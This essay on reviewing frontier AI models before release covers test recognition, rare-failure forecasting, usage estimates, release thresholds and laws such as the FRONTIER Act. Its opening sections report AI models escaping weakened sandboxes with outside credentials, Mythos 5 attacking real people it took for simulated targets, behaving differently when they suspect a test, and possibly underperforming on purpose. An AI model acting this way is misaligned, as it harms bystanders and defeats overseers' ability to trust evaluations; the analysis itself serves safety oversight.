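Alignment evaluations test how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it respects limits when breaking them would help it finish a task. They are useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

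A model may consider that it is being tested without being sure of it or acting on it. The figure would also be less worrying if the model suspected a test nearly as often in ordinary work, because the suspicion then couldn't explain much of any difference between its behavior in tests and in ordinary work. Still, the figure means that reviewers can't assume a model believes a test scenario is real.

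Anthropic took a narrower measurement, checking the model's internal activity for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post about the results, reports such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Readers would need that estimate to correct the scores.

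The same problem affects one of Mythos 5.2's most encouraging results. Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The standard error is only about 0.4 percentage points, so the drop is too large to be luck. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. That suspicion could account for part of the drop, and running more scenarios wouldn't show how much.

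The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models, even though the absolute rates were wrong.

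A model may also behave worse because it thinks it is in a simulation. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation. This seems right, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is still dangerous.

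None of this makes a high capability score doubtful. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has the skills to do so, whether or not it knew the network was simulated. AISI's 96% figure is about alignment evaluations, so it can't be used to estimate the error in hacking or biology scores. A low capability score is less reliable, because a model could in principle underperform on purpose, although Anthropic found no instance of this when it monitored Mythos 5.1.

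Apollo Research (2026) warns that the problem will get harder to detect as models improve. More realistic tests would help for a while, but a scenario that passes for real use with one generation of models may not with the next. Reviewers can also study a model's internal activity and records of its real use, but both require access to the developer's systems. Neither yet gives a reliable way to predict behaviour after release from behaviour in a test.

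### Why screening is still informative

Weak elicitation, small budgets and refusals all make a model look less capable than it is. A high score is strong evidence of a dangerous ability once reviewers have ruled out cheating and leaked answers, and a single success can be enough. A low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Mythos Preview is the best example of a dangerous ability caught before general release. *Claude Mythos*, a review of its system card, notes that it was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer initially withheld entirely from the public. The reviewer mostly took Anthropic's word for what the model could do, but reasoned that false claims would soon have backfired, given the public demonstrations and the number of large companies involved. AISI's own tests then found a marked improvement over earlier models. The success rate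 was very uncertain, but the decision to limit access didn't depend on whether it was 20% or 50%.

Independent evaluators also often agree. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks, which was consistent with Anthropic's view. This agreement is limited evidence because METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and errors in those scores could have made both assessments wrong. METR later criticized Anthropic's August risk report after getting much deeper access to the company. Agreement is more convincing when the evaluators have run different tests on the same version of the model.

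A longer review would reduce only some of the errors in the table, and several of the other remedies have to be in place before it starts.

| Source of error | Effect on the result | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few questions or attempts | Too high or too low | Time, mostly for computing and for writing questions |
| Weak elicitation | Capability looks too low | Time to tune tools and run longer attempts; access to a version without safeguards |
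| Cheating | Capability usually looks too high | Time to read the records; access to the model's reasoning |
| Leaked questions | Capability looks too high | Unpublished tests prepared in advance; access to training data |
| Saturated tests | Differences between strong models disappear | Time before the review to build harder tests |
| Weak link between scores and harm | Too high or too low | New science, especially controlled trials across several generations of models |
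| Version mismatch | Too high or too low | Access to the exact version for release |
| Test recognition | Behaviour may look better or worse than in real use | New science; access to internal activity and records of real use |

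## Estimating how widely a model will be used

Even a perfectly accurate test measures only how a model behaves per request. Total harm also depends on how many people use the model and how often, which nobody can observe before release. Reviewers have to estimate this usage, and some laws refer to it directly.

### Harms that come from popularity

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) counts people as part of a model's reach only if they interact with it directly, for example by typing questions into a chatbot. It excludes people who only read an article the model wrote, because including them would put nearly every internet user within reach of every major model.

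In a study for the European Commission, Röttger and colleagues argue that some risks exist only because many people use the same model. A chatbot that slightly favours one side of a political argument has little effect on any one person, but it could shift public opinion if tens of millions of people use it. The same applies to a model that reinforces gender stereotypes or misleads people about climate change. A model doesn't have to be at the frontier to pose these risks. They consider these risks less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but think the harm is almost certainly happening already.

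A widely used model needs a lower failure rate than a niche one, because more requests mean more chances for a rare failure. But limited use is less reassuring when a model has dangerous capabilities, because a single capable attacker may be enough to cause a disaster.

### Reach in EU and Chinese law

The EU AI Act includes reach in its definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

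Recital 111 goes further and treats a significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. A widely used model with mediocre capabilities therefore fits the recital better than the definition. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't legally binding, so a developer whose model the European Commission designated on reach alone might have grounds to challenge the designation in court.

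The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account when it considers designating a model: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, impact on the internal market due to reach, and the number of registered end-users. The Annex presumes a high impact due to reach once a model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU, but it sets no threshold for end-users. Meeting the business-user threshold settles only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model.

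Because the presumption depends on how many businesses a model is "made available" to, it is easy to predict but a poor measure of use. If a cloud company with 30,000 registered business customers in the EU adds a model to its catalogue, the model arguably passes the threshold that day, even if only 200 customers ever try it. A free chatbot with 50 million users but few business customers might not pass it.

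Article 17 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires a security assessment and filing only for services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization". The agency's earlier *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* had required both for every generative AI service offered to the public. The final rule sets no numerical threshold and depends on what a service could do, so officials can apply it before launch without forecasting how many people will use the service. But a provider can't tell from the wording alone whether the rule covers a specialised service, such as a coding assistant with a discussion forum.

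### Forecasting users before release

The best starting point is the number of people who already use the developer's products. If a company plans to put a new model into an existing chatbot, it can estimate:

monthly requests = existing users × share who will use the new model × requests per user

Suppose the company in the European example has a chatbot with 20 million monthly users. If a quarter of them each send the new model 20 requests a month, it will receive 100 million requests a month. If the share who use it could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and the requests per user from 10 to 40, the forecast ranges from 20 million to 400 million. The company's records of earlier launches should narrow that range, so a reviewer should ask for them.

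The current number of users is only a rough guide to future use, even for a well-known product. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature by October 2025. The figure for the six months to March 2026 was 159.1 million. If both figures count users in the same way, a forecast of no change would have been about 24% too low.

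Distribution contracts help estimate use when a developer reaches people through other companies. A contract to put a model on a phone or in an office program gives a rough upper limit on how many people could use it through that product, but not how many will. A reviewer should also ask whether the model will be switched on by default, since a default assistant will probably get far more use than one that people have to find in a menu.

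A change in a model's price is a better guide to whether its use will rise or fall than to how much. Economists measure the response with an elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. If a developer cuts its price to a tenth of the original and the elasticity stays constant, use grows about threefold at an elasticity of 0.5, tenfold at 1 and 32-fold at 1.5. Without a good estimate of the elasticity for similar models, a reviewer can't tell which increase to expect.

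Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 249 of 714,018 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, accounted for 80% of downloads. If a reviewer estimates how widely an open-weight model will be used by averaging the downloads of comparable models, the result will therefore depend mostly on whether the list includes one of the rare successes.

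### How good are adoption forecasts?

There is very little evidence on how accurately a new model's number of users can be forecast before release. No published study seems to have compared such forecasts with what happened. The study by Bhandari and colleagues comes closest, but its method needs data from after release.

The study uses a formula designed to predict how often other scientists will cite a paper. For each model, three adjustable numbers describe how quickly interest peaks, how long it lasts and how attractive the model is compared with others. The researchers fitted the formula to the growing count of each model's fine-tuned versions. Most fits looked reasonable, but the formula failed on ten of the 50 models with the most fine-tuned versions, including several from Meta's Llama 3 series. These failures make it a weak basis for a legal duty, since the most popular models are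 the ones a reach rule is meant to cover.

Bhandari and colleagues also used 20 days of downloads to forecast that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of release. They published the paper before the 75 days were over, so they couldn't check whether the forecast was right.

### Open weights and other companies' products

A developer that offers a model only through its own website can count its users and limit their number. Both become harder when other companies build products on the model, which they usually do through an API that lets their programs send requests to it. A single business account may belong to an app with two million users. Röttger and colleagues warn that counting API accounts can substantially underestimate how many people use the model, by an amount that is hard to quantify.

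The developer of an open-weight model may not even see which accounts are using it. One download could serve a hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and anyone can copy the files, modify them and share them under another name. A forecast of the model's use can therefore have a sensible minimum but no reliable maximum, so a law shouldn't give the model a lighter review on the grounds that its developer expects few users.

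Röttger and colleagues propose collecting user numbers from the companies that make a model available to users, whether or not they developed it. Each large provider would report three monthly figures for each model: registered users, unique internet addresses for people who don't register, and API users. The authority would add up the figures across providers. They expect hundreds of providers to report, and suggest treating reach as relevant to systemic risk only when a model has millions of users.

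This would solve most of the problem with apps, because the app's owner would report its two million users. Some people would be counted twice, but according to the study, the effect should be negligible. The study leaves out people who run a model privately on their own computers. That is reasonable for measuring political bias across a population, but it is a serious gap for biological weapons, where these users may matter most.

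### Rare failures in 100 million requests

The reasoning behind the rule of three also applies to use after release. If each of n independent requests has a probability p of failure:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The expected number of failures is n × p. The table compares a test of 3,000 requests with the 100 million monthly requests in the example.

| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 tests find at least one failure | Expected failures in 100 million requests |
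|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.3% | 100 |

If all 3,000 tests are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three. The result is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 100,000 failures a month.

Uncertainty about the failure rate is usually much larger than uncertainty about how much the model will be used. If the company forecasts 100 million requests and the model receives 150 million, the upper bound on failures rises from 100,000 to 150,000. Running ten times as many tests without finding a failure would lower the original bound from 100,000 to 10,000. For a developer with a large existing product, better evidence about the failure rate is therefore more useful than a better forecast of use.

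More testing can't close the gap completely, though. For the chance of even one failure in 100 million requests to stay below 5%, the failure rate would have to be under about 1 in 2 billion. Showing that by direct testing would take nearly six billion tests without a single failure.

How much this matters depends on the type of failure. A company might accept 1,000 rude answers a month, but not 1,000 sets of working instructions for a weapon. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but someone who finds a request that causes a failure may repeat or share it.

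### Forecasting failures that never appeared in a test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict rare failures from a small test. Most tests record only whether an answer was harmful. But a model's answers vary, so a request it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the 10,000th try. The researchers estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request, then studied how the highest probabilities rose as they looked at more requests.

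They found a regular pattern, which a simplified example illustrates. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. These probabilities are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 should have about a 1-in-460 chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest in 100,000 about a 1-in-60 chance. The real method fits a line to the ten highest-risk requests in the test.

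The team tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough for a developer to see which risks need work, but if the forecast is 1%, the true value could still be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

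The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, far less than the roughly 33,000-fold increase from 3,000 tests to 100 million requests. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, because measuring every possible harmful answer would have taken much more computation. The experiments were also based on the assumption that people would send the same mix of requests after release as in the test.

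That last assumption is the weakest. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. If a rare kind of request appears in real use but not in the test, the fitted line describes only the common kinds. The paper suggests training models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. This worked in its experiments, but a reviewer can't do it to someone else's finished model.

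Small changes in wording can matter just as much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of a harmful answer to one question about spreading prejudice at about 1 in 8 million. For one of 25 rewordings of that question, the chance was 28%. They also found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of a set of harmful requests when asked each one once. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

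Angell and colleagues can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, so forecasts like Jones and colleagues' would need fewer answers. However, their method requires the model's weights, which most outside reviewers don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this requirement by generating artificial prompts. The researchers tested it on very long and repetitive answers, and caution that its probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often something will happen in real use.

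### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing product can use its own records to make the test more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI then uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model will give them after release.

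OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The simulation predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate for GPT-5.4 than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better on the behaviours whose rates changed most, which are the ones reviewers most need to know about.

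OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In the example, a failure slightly rarer than that would still happen about 500 times a month. The method also can't account for new uses that people take up only once a more capable model exists.

Outside reviewers usually can't see private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used the public WildChat dataset instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still useful. A law could give an official reviewer better data by requiring the developer to run the reviewer's tests on its private records and report only the totals.

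### When to use observed numbers

A law can use observed user numbers instead of a forecast when harm builds up gradually and waiting a few weeks for them does little damage, as with political bias and stereotyping. Observed numbers are also better for a company's first product, because the company has no existing users to base a forecast on.

The EU's Digital Services Act already applies stricter rules to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, and nobody had to forecast its use. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the decision relied on figures OpenAI had itself declared.

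The process was still slow. OpenAI had disclosed a figure well over twice the threshold by October 2025, but the stricter duties don't apply until the end of December 2026. The main difficulty was classifying ChatGPT, rather than counting its users. Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in April the Commission was still analysing whether ChatGPT counted as a search engine. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission eventually called it a "hybrid service" that qualified because it answers users' queries, including by searching the web. A law that relies on observed numbers should therefore define in advance which products count, require monthly reports, and start the extra duties automatically a fixed time after a model crosses the threshold.

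Usage figures collected after release come too late if one failure could be catastrophic or if the developer plans to publish the weights. In those cases, the assessment before release should assume wide use. For a new model in an established product, the law could use the product's current user numbers until figures for the model itself are available. A developer that expects far fewer users could instead commit to a limit on how many people get access, which a regulator can check more easily than a forecast.

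## Turning uncertain results into a release decision

By the end of a review, the reviewer has test scores with known weaknesses and a rough idea of how many people will use the model. To decide on a release, someone also has to judge how common dangerous models are and how much worse it is to release a dangerous one than to delay a safe one.

### Forty models and an imperfect screen

The numbers in this example are invented. Four of the forty new models that come up for screening are dangerous, meaning they would cause serious harm if their developers released them as planned. The screen catches 80% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the safe ones.

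On average, the screen flags 3.2 of the four dangerous models and 3.6 of the 36 safe ones, so about three of the roughly seven flagged models are dangerous. It clears the other 0.8 dangerous models and 32.4 safe ones, so a cleared model still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous.

Although the screen clears 90% of safe models, more than half of its flags are false alarms because safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one. The share of screened models that are dangerous, here 10%, is called the base rate. It affects the meaning of a result as much as the quality of the test does.

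Suppose a shorter review catches only 60% of the dangerous models because testers have less time to find out what each model can do.

| | Full review | Shorter review |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 0.8 of 4 | 1.6 of 4 |
| Safe models flagged | 3.6 of 36 | 3.6 of 36 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 47% | 40% |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 2.4% | 4.7% |

The shorter review finishes sooner and holds up fewer releases, flagging 6 models instead of 6.8. An agency that judged itself only on speed and the number of releases held up would see an improvement, even though it had let through twice as many dangerous models.

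### When to hold a model

Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, D the cost of needlessly delaying a safe model, and H the cost of wrongly releasing a dangerous one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × H. Holding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D, because the delay is needless only if the model is safe. Holding is the better choice when:

p × H > (1 − p) × D

This rearranges to:

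p > D / (D + H)

If a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the reviewer should hold any model whose chance of being unsafe is above 1/101, or about 1%. In the example, even a cleared model has a 2.4% chance, so the reviewer should hold all 40 models. After the full review, releasing the cleared models would make sense only if a wrongful release were less than about 40 times as bad as a needless delay. After the shorter review, the limit would be about 20 times.

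One way to get below the cutoff is to test the cleared models again. If a second test is as accurate as the full review and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, a model that passes both has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. But the mistakes are probably related, because a model whose abilities are hard to elicit may pass both tests. To bring the chance below 1%, the second test has to catch about 64% of the dangerous models that the first missed. A different method is more likely to catch that many than a rerun with new questions. Either kind of second test would also flag about three more safe models.

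Stronger safeguards lower H instead of p. Suppose they prevent 80% of the harm from a dangerous model and cost a tenth as much as a needless delay, through extra computing and wrongly blocked customers. With D set at 1 and H at 100, the expected costs are:

| Model | Release as planned | Release with safeguards | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the full review | 47.06 | 9.51 | 0.53 |
| Cleared by the full review | 2.41 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
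| Cleared by the shorter review | 4.71 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

If the full review clears a model, releasing it with safeguards is clearly the best option, but if only the shorter review has cleared it, holding it is slightly better. A law that shortens the review to spare developers a delay could therefore justify holding models back for longer.

Limited release also lowers H, because fewer people can misuse the model. Neither option works well for a model with published weights.

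The cutoff also depends on how long the hold lasts. If a month's delay counts as a loss of 1 and a year's as a loss of 12, the cutoff rises from 1% for the month to nearly 11% for the year. A law should therefore require less evidence for a short hold than for a long one. The calculation assumes that someone uses the time to test or repair the model, since releasing it unchanged would only postpone the harm.

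### Why people disagree about the inputs

Nobody knows the base rate, the share of models that are dangerous. If only one of the 40 models were dangerous, a model cleared by the full review would have a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, and the reviewer could release it. If ten were dangerous, the chance would be 6.9%, and the same result would justify withholding the model. Past releases don't establish the base rate, because a model that hasn't yet contributed to a disaster may still be capable of it.

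Well-known estimates of AI risk don't help much either. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. That estimate covers the whole technology over many years, so a reviewer can't use it as the probability that one model is dangerous.

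The detection rate is uncertain too, because measuring it requires a collection of models that are already known to be dangerous.

Estimates of H and D vary even more. The FRONTIER Act counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in damage. If a month's delay costs $100 million, a $1 billion disaster gives a ratio of 10 and a cutoff of 9%, while a $100 billion disaster gives a cutoff of 0.1%. The disagreement is partly about values, such as how to price a death, and partly about what a delay costs. AP reports that President Trump sees the AI industry as critical to global competition and an engine of the stock market, which implies a high D.

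These disputes are a reason to publish the inputs to the decision. A reviewer who clears a model with a 2.4% chance of being unsafe has implicitly decided that a wrongful release is less than about 40 times as bad as a needless delay. The public should be able to see and challenge that judgement.

### Proving danger or proving safety

Laws rarely state a probability. They give one side the job of proving something, and that side loses if the evidence is too weak.

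In an ordinary American civil case, the side with the burden of proof has to show that its claim is more likely than not to be true. If a regulator had to prove by that standard that a model was dangerous, it couldn't hold back even a flagged model in the example, which has a 47% chance of being dangerous. A law that puts the burden on the government should therefore require it to prove that the risk is serious, not that harm is likely.

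To issue an emergency order under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary must find that a catastrophic risk is present or impending. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties or very large losses. At a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, which gives the Secretary considerable room for judgement. A 47% chance of catastrophe would surely be "material", but the bill offers little guidance on whether a 2.4% chance would be.

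The bill also requires less proof for the first, shorter suspension. The Secretary can issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary determination. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding with reasons, and each renewal requires a new finding. The higher standard makes sense for longer suspensions because they do more harm if the model turns out to be safe.

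The opposite approach requires the developer to prove that its model is safe. If that meant showing that the chance of danger is below 1%, no model in the example would pass after one round of screening. Such a rule can work only if a developer that can't prove safety has some option other than keeping the model off the market.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that under the company's policy, a model needs stronger safeguards if it reaches a danger threshold, or if the company hasn't yet shown that the model is far enough below it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons.

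Part of the evidence came from a small trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift over the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
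| With Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic considered uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and uplift of five times or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's measured uplift was within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan still contained critical failures. But the company judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger. That was reasonable with groups this small. If the ±13 points are 95% margins of error, the true uplift could be between about 1.4 and 4.4 times.

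Other tests gave similar results. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. Anthropic also ran two sets of virology tasks. It counted a score below 50% as evidence that the model was below the threshold and a score above 80% as evidence that the model had crossed it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one set and 72% on the other.

Sonnet 4's scores of 55% and about 64% also fell between the two marks, but Anthropic decided that the model didn't need the stronger safeguards. The company relied on the evidence as a whole, including Sonnet 4's lower uplift and the specialists' view that the model was little different from its predecessor. The decision may well have been right, but it shows that developers still have a lot of room for judgement even when they publish numerical thresholds.

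Anthropic added AI classifiers that monitored conversations and blocked help with biological weapons, and it strengthened protection against theft of the model's weights. It expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests, so it offered exemptions to vetted organisations. It could act quickly because it had decided, after its previous model, to prepare these measures before knowing whether they were necessary.

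Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold takes longer the closer the model is to it. A fixed review period is therefore most likely to be too short for the models that are hardest to judge. Anthropic said it might remove Opus 4's safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

This was release with safeguards, the middle option in the cost table. But outsiders can't tell whether the decision met a 1% cutoff, because an uplift of 2.53 times isn't a probability of disaster. Anthropic acknowledged it wasn't sure how uplift in a trial translates to the real world.

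### Reasonable care

A law can also judge the developer's conduct, without requiring proof that the model is safe or dangerous. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula in American negligence law, people are careless if they leave out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. In the example, safeguards for a model cleared by the full review cost 0.1 and prevent 1.93 in expected harm, so a careful developer would add them.

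This standard is flexible and encourages developers to consider each precaution separately. But courts usually apply it after someone has been hurt, and they often look to industry custom, which is still changing quickly for frontier models. The threat of a lawsuit is also weaker when the possible damage far exceeds what the company could pay. A developer could take every reasonable precaution and still release a dangerous model if no available test revealed the danger.

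### Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk

Under the FRONTIER Act's main standard, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. Rep. Trahan's office describes this as the benchmark for assessments by IVOs, the bill's licensed private assessors.

The bill is right in principle to weigh benefits, because a model that can attack software can also help to repair it, and delaying release loses some of those benefits. But the bill compares risk with a model's total benefits, which are usually much larger than the benefits lost during a short delay. Suppose the total benefits are 20 times those lost in a needless delay. A model picked at random from the 40, with no screening, has an expected harm of 0.1 × 100, or 10 times that loss. It would pass, although a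 hold or cheap safeguards would avoid most of the harm.

An IVO has to recommend the corrections "necessary to achieve acceptable levels" of mitigation. If the model's benefits already outweigh its risk, no corrections are necessary. A better test would be whether releasing the model now, as planned, adds more benefit than risk compared with the safest practical alternative.

The bill's comparison seems to include all anticipated benefits, but it includes a harm only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that helped criminals commit a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but none of it would count as catastrophic under the bill.

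The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects first that the bill would override state laws. It also argues, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill leaves this cost-benefit analysis to companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems. The example supports the second objection. If a developer bears the full cost of a delay but expects to bear only a tenth of the harm from a disaster, its own cutoff is about 9%. If no extra safeguards were available, it would release the models cleared under either review, even though society would lose less if it held them. ARI does credit the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment.

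Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far. He argues that technical standards written into a statute would soon be outdated, whereas licensed experts can revise their methods as models change. The Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and step in only when a catastrophe was imminent. Assessors could lose their licences for poor work, which would give them a reason to be rigorous.

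King makes a good case for leaving the technical methods out of the statute, but this doesn't fully answer ARI. An IVO reports at least every six months, but the company still decides whether to release each model. It must tell the IVO within 14 days what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, though the bill itself doesn't require it to carry them out. Regulations under the bill could make some corrections mandatory, which would make a big difference.

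### Who should decide

The developer knows the model best and can decide fastest. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided on Opus 4's safeguards after one internal team had tested the model and another had criticised the findings. The process was careful, but both decision-makers worked for the company.

A licensed assessor is more independent, though the company still chooses which one to hire. King expects developers to avoid assessors known to be slow or incompetent. Avoiding incompetent ones is good, but a thorough assessor may also be slow. The bill partly offsets the pressure to be quick, because an IVO can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make.

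An agency can take account of harm to the public, but officials will tend to set the cutoff too low if the public blames them for disasters and rarely notices needless delays. The agency may also lack staff. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a forum post, lists the duties of the bill's new Under Secretary, which include writing several sets of regulations, licensing IVOs and reviewing every incident and risk report from developers. Another post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, notes that the bill appropriates no money for this work and that nothing obliges the Secretary to act on a warning. It estimates that only about five companies would need an IVO.

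Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. This would fill a gap, because a 2.4% chance of disaster may be too small to justify an emergency order but too large to ignore. A rival House bill would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

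Courts are poorly suited to making the initial release decision, because judges have no special ability to interpret a model's score on a virology test. They are better at checking whether an official considered the evidence, gave reasons and treated companies alike.

The best arrangement would probably separate the technical judgement from the political one. An assessor that the developer didn't choose would estimate the probability that a model is dangerous, with a range. An agency would follow principles set by the legislature and publish in advance the cutoff above which a release would be held, with a lower cutoff for short holds than for long ones. The developer could then choose how to get below the cutoff, by adding safeguards, limiting access or gathering more evidence. If the developer challenged a decision, a court could check whether the agency had applied its published rule without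 deciding whether the model was safe.

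## What the law does when the time runs out

An agency can apply a published cutoff only if it has an assessment to compare with the cutoff. Sometimes the deadline will pass before the assessment is finished, because a test broke, the developer sent the wrong version or the reviewers were busy with another company's model. The law then needs a default rule, which determines who bears the consequences of the unfinished work.

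### Four default rules

Suppose the law sets a 30-day review period, and the company that plans to release its model on day 240 gives official reviewers access on day 210. The company takes nine days to supply a version without safeguards. By day 240, the reviewers have finished testing the model's ability in hacking but not in biology.

| Default rule | Earliest release | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
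| Deemed clearance | Day 240 | The public, which gets a model with unfinished biology tests |
| One 15-day extension | Day 255 | The developer, up to a known limit |
| Clock stops while material is missing | Day 249 | The developer, for its own delay only |
| No release without a decision | Unknown | The developer, with no limit |

Deemed clearance favours developers because it gives them a firm launch date and stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. But it also rewards stalling, mainly by companies that expect a bad result. They can answer questions late or submit their models when reviewers are busiest.

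An extension helps reviewers who have nearly finished. But the agency may use it every time, turning a 30-day review into a 45-day one. A law could allow only one extension and require a named official to list the unfinished tests and explain why they matter.

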